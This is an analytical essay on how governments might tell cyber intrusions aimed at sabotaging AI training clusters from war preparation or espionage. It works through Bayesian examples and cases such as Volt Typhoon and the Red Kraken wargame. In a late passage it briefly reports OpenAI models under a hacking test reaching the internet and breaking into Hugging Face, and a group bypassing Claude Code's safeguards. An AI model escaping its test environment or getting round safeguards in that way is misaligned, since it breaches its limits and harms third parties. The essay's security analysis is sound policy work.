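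Breadth is the most useful of these. *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, from the US Air Force's Air University, describes the Typhoon campaigns as an attempt both to slow American forces and to destroy public confidence in essential services. Both aims require access to many kinds of infrastructure, including container ports, which an AI saboteur would gain nothing from stopping.

However, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could deter an AI project before it goes online by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI. A government following that advice would want footholds in ports and water plants too, so its hackers would look just like hackers preparing for a war.

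How far an intruder has moved into operational technology (OT) helps investigators tell spies from saboteurs, but not AI sabotage from preparation for war. The intruder's tools help even less, because spies and both kinds of saboteur can use stolen passwords, and careful attackers keep their attack code on their own systems. If investigators did find that code, it might settle the question, because a program that tampered with model training would be hard to explain as part of a plan to delay troopships.

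The date of a break-in can rule out some motives for it. CISA and its partners found footholds dating from early 2019 or before, about six years before Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM. It is hard to believe that hackers broke into American water utilities that early to stop a superintelligence project, though they could use that access for this purpose later.

The timing of an attack can be more revealing than anything before it, but it comes too late to prevent the damage. *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Pleasants, 2026) describes how Russian military hackers cut power in Ukraine in October 2022 just as missiles were hitting Ukrainian cities. The timing made it clear, without any study of the code, that the blackout was part of the war. A blackout during a large training run would be much weaker evidence of AI sabotage, because the biggest developers are training something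 most of the time.

### Data centres are targets in ordinary wars

Location near a cluster has been a less convincing sign of AI sabotage since March 2026, when data centers were damaged in a war. American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reports that Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states. On 1 March, drone strikes damaged three Amazon sites, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain.

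Amazon divides its Emirati region into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes took two of the three offline. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, judged this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes disrupted banking, payments and other services, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

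At first it wasn't obvious that Iran had meant to hit the Amazon data centres. B360's *Drones hit Amazon data centres, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) notes that stray weapons had already damaged a number of Gulf cities. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards later explained the Bahrain strike by saying the site served the American military.

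Yet Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) carries a statement from Amazon that the drones "directly struck" only the two Emirati sites, and that a drone landing nearby damaged the one in Bahrain. Iran therefore gave this reason for the one site that its drones did not hit directly. They may have missed, or the Guards may have claimed a stray drone as a success. Either way, an attacker's account of a strike is not conclusive, even when the attack is physical and the attacker admits it.

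*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military runs an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on Amazon's cloud. The military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. As armed forces come to depend on AI, their enemies have more reason to cut power to the data centers that run it. A Chinese officer planning for a war over Taiwan might put a large AI cluster on the same target list as a port.

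### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a government initially gives a 0.6 probability to preparation for war, 0.1 to AI sabotage and 0.3 to espionage, and assumes for now that the hackers have only one purpose.

The defender then finds a foothold in a utility that serves an AI cluster. To update its view, it has to estimate how likely this discovery would be under each explanation. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for war preparation, 0.6 for AI sabotage and 0.3 for espionage. War planners have many other targets, but this utility is a plausible one, so the probability for war preparation is only slightly lower than for AI sabotage.

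By Bayes' rule, the government multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood. This gives 0.30 for war, 0.06 for AI sabotage and 0.09 for espionage, which add up to 0.45. Dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of 0.67, 0.13 and 0.20. The government has learned very little from the discovery about whether the hackers want to fight a war or stop an AI project.

Suppose the defender also finds the same hackers in the networks of ports and water plants. It judges the probability of such a finding to be 0.6 if the aim were war, 0.05 if it were AI sabotage and 0.3 if it were espionage. The probability of war then rises to 0.86, and that of AI sabotage falls almost to zero.

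Suppose instead that the government searches everywhere and finds the hackers only in utilities that serve clusters. It estimates that the probability of this finding would be 0.05 if the hackers were preparing for war, 0.7 if they were preparing for AI sabotage, and 0.1 if they were spying. AI sabotage then becomes the leading explanation.

| What the government knows | War | AI sabotage | Espionage |
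|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| One foothold in a utility serving a cluster | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus footholds in ports and water plants | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| The same, but a full search finds only utilities serving clusters | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.14 |

(The last row adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

The government's conclusion depends mainly on how widely the hackers have spread, which it can't measure from a sample of their victims. It can show that a campaign is broad from as few as two cases, such as one port and one water plant, but to show that a campaign is narrow, it would have to search nearly everywhere and find nothing. Nobody has a complete list of Volt Typhoon's victims, and hackers who now leave some networks within hours may be gone before the search.

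Where investigators look matters as much as how many networks they check. Suppose hackers have footholds in 40 organisations, ten of which are utilities serving clusters. If investigators find two of the 40 at random, the chance that both serve clusters is about 6%. But if an AI company has asked them to check only the utilities around its data centres, any two they find will both serve clusters. The government could not then infer from the discovery how far the campaign extends, and should keep the probabilities in the second row.

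The results also depend on the starting probabilities. Because there is no public case of AI sabotage, a sceptic might start it at 0.02 instead of 0.1 and add the difference to war. After the full search, the sceptic would put war at 0.49, AI sabotage at 0.24 and espionage at 0.26. Two reasonable officials with these different starting probabilities would therefore disagree about the most likely explanation, even after an ideal search.

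A state might also collect footholds in ports and water plants to deter an AI project by threatening non-AI targets, which makes these footholds weaker evidence of preparation for war. The probability of finding them under AI sabotage could then be 0.4 instead of 0.05. With the same starting probabilities, the probability of war preparation would fall from 0.86 to 0.78, and that of AI sabotage would rise from 0.01 to 0.10.

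### How sure does the defender need to be?

A government can act without knowing why the hackers are there, but it has to compare the losses from being wrong in each direction. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, in which the government takes precautions against a wartime attack that nobody was planning. Let *M* be the loss from a miss, in which the attack comes and does damage that the precautions would have prevented.

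If the war reading has probability *p*, taking precautions has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and doing nothing has an expected loss of *p* × *M*. Precautions are better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The government should then take precautions in all three cases, including the last, where it thinks AI sabotage is nearly three times as likely as war. If the two mistakes would do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, and the government should take precautions only in the first two cases.

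A threshold as low as 5% is reasonable for inexpensive measures, such as practising how to run substations by hand, testing the generators at a nearby base or warning other utilities, but not for retaliation. If striking back at China by mistake would do 20 times as much harm as failing to strike back when it was justified, the threshold for retaliation would be about 95%, and none of the three cases reaches it.

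The rule works for AI sabotage too. A developer can copy its checkpoints to another site at little cost, so it might also use a threshold of about 5%. It would then act after the first foothold and after the full search, but not after the discovery in ports and water plants. A government can prepare for war while the developer protects its training run, and neither has to wait until someone decides which explanation is right.

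Evicting the intruder makes sense under every explanation, because a spy, a war planner and an AI saboteur would all lose the access they need. Deciding when to do it is harder. Watching the intruder first, as federal agents did at Littleton, can show which machines interest them and perhaps which other victims they are visiting, but it leaves the utility exposed. Eviction also means changing stolen passwords and keys, or the intruder can come back.

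### When the hackers have more than one purpose

The three explanations can all be true of the same intrusion. An intruder could use a single foothold in a utility to steal documents now, interrupt an AI cluster next year and black out a city in a war.

The American operations against Iran are the closest precedent. Kello describes Nitro Zeus as one hunt for weaknesses in which American hackers targeted the nuclear site at Fordo and also got into Iran's financial, transport and air-defence systems. On that account, an Iranian investigator who found every foothold would have seen sabotage of a weapons programme and preparation for war in the same campaign. The *New York Times* treated the planned attack on Fordo as a separate operation from the war plan. On that account, the same government was behind both plans, so identifying the hackers as American would not have told the Iranians which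 plan a particular foothold belonged to.

The 0.01 in the worked example is therefore the probability that the hackers came only for AI sabotage. Hackers who wanted both to prepare for war and to be able to stop an AI project would leave the same broad pattern as hackers preparing only for war. Finding them in ports and water plants is good evidence that they have a wartime purpose, but hardly any evidence that they have no interest in AI.

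Beijing could also add AI sabotage as a purpose after gaining access. If officials decided that an American AI project had become dangerous, they could search the networks they had already compromised for utilities that served its clusters. The hackers maintaining that access would not have to do anything new until the order came, and might not know that the plan had changed. Clients of a contractor such as QTFY might also want the same access for different reasons.

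This applies mostly to footholds in shared infrastructure. An intrusion confined to a developer's training systems would look different. Someone planning a war next year has little reason to spoil a model that may not be in use by then, and would gain more by attacking the models the American military already runs. A spy might well break into the training systems, but would want to copy the model and leave it intact. An intruder who only altered training data or made the chips fail would be hard to explain except as an AI saboteur.

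But this kind of interference is also easy to miss. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of a training run are hard to predict even without tampering, which gives an attacker cover. Pleasants, an officer in the US Army Reserve, likewise warns that an attack on the software that distributes work among the chips can look like an engineering fault. Going back to an old checkpoint would take time, so a saboteur who only wanted to slow the project down would still have caused some delay.

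## How would Washington and Beijing read an intrusion they could not classify?

Washington would probably treat an unexplained Chinese foothold in a power company as preparation for a war over Taiwan, even if the company's largest customer was an AI cluster. Beijing would probably also treat an American foothold in its grid as preparation for war, although it has better reasons than Washington to suspect an attempt to hold back its AI industry. Officials on both sides could reach these conclusions before investigators had learned much from the network, because they already have a settled view of what the other side's hackers are trying to do.

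### From the utility to the White House

Suppose a Texas power company finds an intruder in a network that serves both a large AI cluster and an air force base. Its security staff can see which machines and accounts the intruder used. They can't see whether the same intruder is in other companies' networks, and they may not realise that a foreign government is involved until someone tells them, as the FBI told Littleton. NERC's security standards give the grid companies they cover one hour to report a serious compromise, but the hour starts only once the staff decide that the incident qualifies.

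CISA and the FBI first have to find the intrusion among a great deal of other hacking. Guzman, in *16th Air Force Accelerates OT Cyber Defense to Secure Warfighting Systems*, reports that CISA saw malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water and wastewater systems in July 2026. The agencies can then compare the intrusion with others and perhaps attribute it to a known group. Private companies own most of the infrastructure, and an article from Air University warns that divided federal, state and local authority over it complicates united action in a crisis.

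The intelligence agencies may have human sources or intercepted messages that show what the hackers' superiors want. The White House receives a summary of all this and adds what it knows about relations with Beijing.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually lack | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility's security staff | The machines and accounts the intruder used | Other victims, and often the intruder's identity | Littleton's intruders had been inside for up to 289 days when the FBI called |
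| CISA and the FBI | Similar intrusions and the relay networks behind them | Victims nobody has found, and orders from Beijing | Agents watched the intruders at Littleton for about a month |
| Intelligence agencies | Intercepted messages, human sources and Chinese military movements | Direct evidence of why hackers chose a particular network | The Five Eyes named Volt Typhoon about two years after the earliest activity Microsoft had found |
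| The White House | A summary, and the state of relations with Beijing | Technical detail and time | About a week to state publicly that it saw no sign of an attack in November 2026 |

Nobody in this chain would normally know whether the cluster was in the middle of an important training run unless the developer told them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a central channel between infrastructure operators, the federal government and the leading AI companies, but S&P Global describes its purpose as patching flaws before hackers exploit them. Officials could also use the channel to ask what a cluster was doing that week, though they might not think to do so.

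Washington tends to adopt its default reading once CISA and the FBI identify the intruder. The agencies have already judged, with high confidence, that Volt Typhoon positions itself to disrupt operational technology, so an analyst who attributes a new foothold to that group starts with a published assessment of the group's purpose.

The same evidence can support a reading of espionage or of prepositioning, depending on which hackers it is attributed to. After the Justice Department seized QTFY's hacking platforms in August 2026, Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* (2026) quoted Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Shah thought the length of the campaign and the evidence of data theft suggested "classic espionage", although QTFY's targets included the Energy Department. The agencies had treated equally long access as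 a sign that Volt Typhoon was prepositioning.

American commanders also expect hacking to come first in a war. Air Combat Command quotes its commander, General Adrian Spain, calling cyberspace almost certainly "the first contested domain in any conflict". According to DefenseScoop, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who leads the Air Force's cyber forces, warned in September 2025 that threats like Volt Typhoon could let China wage "total war" against the United States. These officers have to get aircraft off the ground in a crisis, so they have good reason to plan for the worst. They are also unlikely to be the first to suggest that an intruder near their base was targeting a local data centre rather than the base.

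### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, hackers broke into at least 11 US Defense Department systems while Washington was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf during a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Officials wondered whether Iraq was attacking, according to the National Security Archive (2023), which has published documents from the investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise.

They had three reasons. The intrusions began just as the deployment did. The systems were unclassified but handled the logistics, administration and accounting that the military needed to send forces abroad. Investigators had also traced some of the traffic to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, called the intrusions the "most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had seen.

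After three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older teenager in Israel who had been guiding them.

The clues were all accurate but weak. Hackers anywhere could have routed their traffic through the Emirati provider. The teenagers were exploiting a known flaw in a common operating system, and they found it at Harvard and Notre Dame as well as on military bases. Harvard gave the FBI its records on 13 February, and a list of victims that included universities should have made an Iraqi plan to disrupt the deployment seem somewhat less likely. It was not strong evidence, because state hackers also route attacks through university computers.

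Legal rules slowed the investigation. To obtain certain records, investigators had to give a court specific facts showing that the records were relevant to a criminal case. Eleven days after Harvard handed over its records, agents were still seeking users' consent for a full backup. Papers from the FBI (1998) show that in late March, a month after the intrusions ended, officials asked the attorney general to pass details of the case to the National Security Council through the White House's lawyers. By then, Pentagon leaders had known about the intrusions for weeks.

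### Viasat and the Polish power plants

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by Viasat, an American company. The Ukrainian government and army used the network. Viasat later said the hackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device and sent the modems ordinary management commands that overwrote their memory.

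The United States, Britain and the European Union formally blamed Russia on 10 May, eleven weeks after the attack. The invasion had made the purpose easy to guess long before then. But the attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. An engineer there who didn't know about the invasion could reasonably have concluded that someone was attacking the German power supply.

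Russia seems to have gained little military benefit from its opening cyberattacks on Ukrainian communications and energy. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that the attacks were limited in scale and that Ukraine recovered quickly.

The Viasat attack might lead officials to expect an invasion whenever hackers destroy energy equipment. On 29 December 2025, during snow and freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, describes the operation as purely destructive and compares it to arson. The hackers damaged controllers at the wind and solar farms, so the grid operator lost communication with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.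 At the heat and power plant, security software blocked malware meant to wipe the computers.

Russia did not invade Poland after the attack. CERT Polska could tell that the hackers wanted to destroy machines, because the malware could do little else, but that didn't explain why anyone would want those machines destroyed that week.

Two details of the Polish case suggest how hard it is to classify an intrusion early. The hackers had been inside the large plant's network long before the attack and had stolen sensitive information about how it operated. A defender who had caught them a few weeks sooner would have had good evidence that their purpose was spying. The choice of targets could also mislead an analyst. The attack on the manufacturer came on the same day and used the same malware as the attack on the plant, but CERT Polska considers it opportunistic and unrelated to the other targets,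 so an analyst who assumed that all the attacks had one purpose would have been wrong.

Investigators also disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska pointed to a group that analysts link to the FSB, Russia's main security service (The Hacker News, 2026). The security companies ESET and Dragos blamed a different group, with moderate confidence.

The full extent of the operation took much longer to emerge. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, describes an attack on a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The hackers shut down its steam turbine and water treatment system, but operators restored both before anyone lost heat. Investigators took more than three months to work out that the hackers had entered through a private mobile network connecting the plant's equipment. The network was set up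 to let any device on it contact any other.

### The November 2026 outages

Officials can face the same question when nobody has broken in. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and an internal network at the NSA. The FAA outage grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the outages appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, and that neither the government nor the companies found evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages.

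Many people suspected an intrusion anyway. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports panic buying, and *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that politicians in both parties feared foreign adversaries were secretly responsible.

Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, and Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, added to the confusion by giving varying explanations for the grounding of flights. Mullin said on television that AI might be to blame, citing conversations with technology executives he didn't name. On 18 November he told a House committee that he was "98 percent confident" that foreign hackers had nothing to do with it. The FBI's deputy director testified that the bureau's cyber teams had been involved from the first day and had found no sign of malicious activity. The White House took the same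 position that day in *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026). *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026) describes mounting criticism of the government's response at the time.

The government's explanation is convincing, partly because several of the organisations identified specific faults. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix it had begun installing that summer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's network had failed to restart properly after technicians patched PHP, a widely used programming language in which AI had recently helped to find serious flaws. Rushed security fixes can therefore cause outages that people blame on hackers.

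A real intrusion became public at about the same time. Someone had breached an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available information. A person familiar with the case told the Associated Press that the problem had been fixed, but it was not clear who was responsible. If China had been holding a large military exercise around Taiwan that week, officials would have found it much harder to treat the breach and the outages as coincidence.

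### Red Kraken

On 21 July 2026, CSIS simulated such a crisis, with members of two House committees playing Washington and an AI agent called Red Kraken playing Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names three Republicans and two Democrats who took part.

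The game's scenario began in the summer of 2027. China was holding its largest exercise yet around Taiwan and had effectively cut the island off. The players didn't know whether Beijing wanted to coerce Taiwan, blockade it or invade. American intelligence then reported that Chinese hackers were targeting the ports, railways and airports that US forces would need. Some attacks caused immediate disruption, while others seemed designed to preserve access for later.

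Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five involved AI or information, such as logistics software and the sensors that feed it. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

In the first round, the Americans spread their defences widely, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days while railways and airports kept running. When the Americans moved to protect the main transport hubs, it attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software and IT services that connect shippers to the military. In the last round, it corrupted the data that undefended AI logistics software used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. CSIS measured Red Kraken's success by the time China gained rather than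 by permanent damage.

CSIS argues that even a three-day disruption could matter because it could "consume senior attention" while leaders tried to decide whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or starting one. This is plausible, but the game's designers did not measure it. CSIS held the game behind closed doors, as it had announced in *Opening Remarks* (2026), and has published no record of how long the players argued about China's purpose.

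A port disruption of three to five days would end before investigators had finished any of the real cases described here. They took about a week to reassure Congress about the November outages, three weeks to find the teenagers, and months to explain the attack on the smaller Polish plant.

The exercise is weaker evidence about how China would behave. CSIS concludes that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively, but there was no real Chinese decision to compare it with, and an agent trained on past operations will tend to repeat what analysts already expect. The game also could not test whether players would think of AI sabotage, because it opened with a crisis over Taiwan and its ten targets did not include a data centre training an advanced model. The only AI targeted in the game was software that helps to move troops, so those attacks were part of the war. Someone who finds an intruder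 tampering with training data would therefore need to know what the model is for before drawing any conclusion.

### Less time to judge

AI agents speed up an attack more than they speed up the judgement of its purpose. *Air Force Officials Warn AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines to Minutes* (Bennet, 2026) reports Hensley's warning about how quickly attacks now unfold. Investigators can also use AI to search logs and analyse malware, which should save them days. But they will still need court orders and the cooperation of private companies, and AI cannot recover instructions from Beijing that no agency has intercepted.

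Both governments have reason to use these tools. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes that the American cyber strategy of March 2026 promises AI agents for defence and disruption. It also notes that in November 2025 Anthropic judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The most useful clue to a campaign's purpose is how widely the hackers have spread, and faster hacking could also make that clue less reliable. At present, breaking into ports, water plants and railways takes skilled people a long time, so a government that did it probably wanted access to all of them. If AI agents could do the same work quickly and with little human effort, a state interested only in a rival's AI project might collect footholds everywhere and decide later which to keep. Defenders who found its hackers in a port would then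 learn less about what the state intended.

There may also be more accidents. Bahrami and colleagues cite the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that hackers who gain speed, intensity or control tend to lose the other two, but believe AI will loosen this constraint. Until it does, a faster operation is more likely to spread to systems its planners never meant to touch, such as the power supply of an air base.

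Some intrusions may have no government behind them. CSIS describes an incident, disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability gained access to the internet. To complete the test, they used stolen passwords and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An investigator who saw only the victim's logs might well have suspected a state, as the Pentagon did in 1998.

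*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI agent, and they asked above all for faster attribution. Attribution alone would not have been enough for the Texas utility, because its investigators could be certain that the hackers were Chinese and still not know whether their target was the base or the cluster.

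In another RAND exercise, one closer to that problem, players who thought the first country to build human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Officials with that belief would be the most likely to suspect AI sabotage and the least willing to wait for evidence.

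### How Beijing would read American access

In late February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and other sensitive networks. Asia Business Daily's account of that report, *U.S. Department of Defense Begins Developing AI Weapons to Penetrate Chinese Networks*, says the results would be used in American war plans. OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations* says the tools would also be used against other adversaries.

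China's foreign ministry answered within days. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), Mao Ning accused the United States of "pre-positioning against China's critical infrastructure" since before the development of AI. American officials also use the word "pre-positioning" for Volt Typhoon. Mao said that China had raised its concerns with Washington through several channels. Zhao (2026), in *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms*, reports that China promised to take all necessary measures.

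In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. By the ministry's account, the NSA began stealing data from employees' phones in March 2022, used stolen passwords to enter the center's computers from April 2023, and later deployed 42 hacking tools. The ministry warned that damage to the center could disrupt communications, finance, electricity, transport and space launches. It described stolen information and unauthorized access, and judged the danger by what the hackers could do next, much as American agencies do with Volt Typhoon.

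In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they called NSA agents and offered rewards for information about them. They accused the three of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, held in the city that February, and said the operation had also targeted energy, transport, water and communications organisations and defence research institutes in the surrounding province. If the accusations were true, Chinese investigators would find it hard to tell whether the Americans were spying or preparing for war, since the targets suited both.

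Both accusations came during trade disputes with Washington, and both rest on the Chinese government's own accounts. They are better evidence of how Beijing wants others to see American hacking than of what the NSA did. Still, OODA Loop quotes the US president as saying of China, "We spy like hell on them."

Chinese analysts can also point to American operations against other countries' power supplies, such as the Nitro Zeus plan for Iran. In June 2019, the *New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling code in Russia's grid, partly as a warning and partly to prepare for conflict. President Trump denied the report. According to the newspaper, two officials believed that Trump had not been briefed in detail on the operation, and others were reluctant to brief him in case he cancelled it or mentioned it to foreigners. Trump may therefore have had no intention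 behind the operation for a Russian analyst to discover.

The most recent case is Venezuela, where Caracas briefly lost power as American forces arrived in January 2026. Bahrami and colleagues count this as a cyber effect supporting the operation, but they give it only a few lines and don't explain how anyone caused the blackout. If they are right, the United States has used access to a city's power supply to help a military raid, and Chinese planners would have good reason to expect the same in a war over Taiwan.

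Suppose China found American hackers in the grid that feeds one of its AI clusters. The Venezuelan case and the Pentagon's reported plans would point to preparation for war. But Beijing could make a stronger case for AI sabotage than Washington could in the reverse situation. The United States openly restricts China's access to advanced chips, American writers have publicly discussed sabotaging Chinese AI, and Stuxnet showed that Washington will damage another country's equipment to slow a weapons programme.

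Under the theory behind MAIM, however, the country that is behind sabotages the leader. Representative McCaul said at the Red Kraken exercise that China was three to five months behind in AI. A government in the lead has less to fear from its rival's next model, though it might still attack to protect that lead. Chinese officials might not find it very useful to distinguish AI sabotage from preparation for war in any case. If they see chip controls and military pressure as two parts of one policy to contain China, they could conclude that the hackers had both purposes.

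An intrusion's location could make it look more alarming. China's plan to move computing inland includes hubs in Gansu and Inner Mongolia, far from the coast facing Taiwan, which should make preparation for an ordinary Taiwan war a less likely explanation for a foothold there. But both regions also contain fields of missile silos, which researchers found in satellite photographs in 2021. Although the regions are vast and a silo and a data centre need not share any equipment, an investigator in Beijing would have to consider a threat to China's nuclear forces, which is worse than either AI sabotage or preparation for a Taiwan war.

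Far less is known about how findings from a Chinese investigation get from an engineer to the leadership. Two state-owned companies run most of China's grid, so Beijing could order a search of nearly all of it and might learn how far the intruders had spread sooner than Washington could. But no legislature would question a Chinese minister in public within a week, as the House committee questioned Mullin, and an official who suspected war would have little to gain from arguing for a less serious explanation.

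### Would a Taiwan crisis harden the two readings?

A crisis over Taiwan would make both governments even more inclined to read an intrusion as preparation for war. This would be partly justified, because a foothold discovered while warships are gathering is more likely to be meant for war than one discovered in a quiet year.

A crisis could raise the starting probability of war enough to outweigh good evidence of another purpose. In the worked example, a government started with probabilities of 0.6 for war, 0.1 for AI sabotage and 0.3 for espionage. It updated them when it found one foothold in a utility serving an AI cluster, and again when a full search found the hackers only in such utilities. This raised the probability of AI sabotage to 0.64. If a crisis changes the starting probabilities to 0.85, 0.03 and 0.12, the same two updates, with the same likelihoods, give about 0.57 for war,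 0.34 for AI sabotage and 0.10 for espionage. War is then the leading explanation, even though the search found the hackers only in utilities serving AI clusters.

Governments look harder for intruders during a crisis, so they find more. Some of the footholds would be years old, but officials hearing about a dozen discoveries in a week could easily mistake them for a dozen new intrusions in preparation for war. Analysts would need to date each break-in before counting it, which is slow and sometimes impossible if the hackers have wiped the logs.

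A crisis would also bring more information. Satellite images can show whether China is loading troopships, and a foothold discovered while the ships stay in port is weaker evidence of a coming war. In the Red Kraken game, though, the military exercise around Taiwan was ambiguous, so the players couldn't use it to tell what the hacking was for.

A crisis over AI could lead officials to read an intrusion as AI sabotage rather than preparation for war. If an American company announced that its systems were improving themselves without human help, officials would suspect sabotage as soon as the company's cluster lost power, perhaps prematurely. The failed joint in Virginia in July 2026 would have looked very suspicious during such a crisis. But Washington has spent years thinking about Taiwan and has so far done very little public planning for attacks on AI projects, so its officials would probably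 keep assuming that an intrusion was preparation for war until something forced them to reconsider.

States have so far escalated cyber conflicts only within cyberspace, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), though few past operations hit a nuclear power's essential services during a military crisis.

Cheap precautions would make sense for both sides even if war were unlikely, but some American officers also want to retaliate. Breaking Defense quotes Hensley asking, "What is it that we can do to attack them for attacking us?"

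Even a precaution could alarm the other side. If American utilities all changed their passwords and closed their networks to outsiders in the same week, Chinese commanders would lose their wartime access just when they valued it most. Some might argue for using it before it was gone.

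## What could make the two easier to tell apart?

A measure would help a defender tell AI sabotage from preparation for war only if it made the two leave different evidence. A Chinese promise that a foothold has nothing to do with Taiwan would not help, since Beijing could make it whatever the foothold's purpose. Most proposals would change only what governments say to each other. Those that would change the evidence are slow and expensive because they involve building power plants or searching far more networks.

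### Separate power for AI clusters

A developer could give its cluster a power supply that nobody else uses. A Chinese officer who wanted to delay troopships or frighten a town would gain little from breaking into that supply, but a saboteur who wanted to stop the AI project would still need to break into it.

The earlier worked example shows how much this could help. A foothold in a utility that served a cluster and other customers raised the probability of AI sabotage only from 0.10 to 0.13. Suppose the defender instead finds the foothold in a plant that supplies only one cluster, and puts the chance of such a finding at 0.05 if the hackers were preparing for war, 0.5 if preparing for AI sabotage and 0.1 if spying. With the same starting probabilities, this single discovery makes AI sabotage the most likely explanation.

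The result depends on who uses the cluster. If the armed forces run AI models there, a war planner also has a reason to cut its power. Raising the first likelihood from 0.05 to 0.2 makes war the leading explanation again.

| Where the defender finds the foothold | War | AI sabotage | Espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A utility serving a cluster and other customers | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| A plant serving only a cluster with no military work | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
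| A plant serving only a cluster that the military also uses | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

(The second row adds up to 0.99 because of rounding.)

Under MAIM, their scheme of deterrence by sabotage, Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to put large data centres in remote areas, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. They call this "city avoidance". Their aim is to keep cities out of the crossfire, but distance would also help investigators a little, because a remote utility has fewer other customers who might interest a hacker. Distance is a weaker signal than separate power, because a remote data centre can still share a grid with a military site. The cluster in Abilene, for example, is far from any big city but shares a regional grid with a bomber base.

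Some developers already have their own power plants, but a site that also keeps a grid connection, as Abilene does, gives a saboteur two ways to attack its power supply. A foothold in the grid is then as hard to interpret as it would be if the site had no plant of its own.

The main drawback is that an isolated site is easier to attack. A government that would hesitate to black out hospitals could cut off such a cluster without harming anyone nearby, and a site with no grid connection can't draw power from elsewhere if its own plant fails. Hendrycks and colleagues might accept this, since MAIM works only if clusters stay vulnerable. They cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and they want a similar understanding that neither side will bury its data centres. An American developer has less reason to agree, because it would be making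 its cluster easier to attack in order to help the government work out the motive for any attack.

### Agreed ladders and inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues also want rival governments to agree on a ladder of escalation, so that neither side would mistake an attack on an AI project for the start of a larger conflict. Their example ladder includes cyberattacks on the power plants that supply a data centre.

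The ladder ranks attacks, but a defender usually finds only a foothold. The access a state would need to attack a cluster's power plant might also let it black out a city. An agreed ladder that included power plants could even make matters worse, because each government would have an accepted reason to be inside the other's grid.

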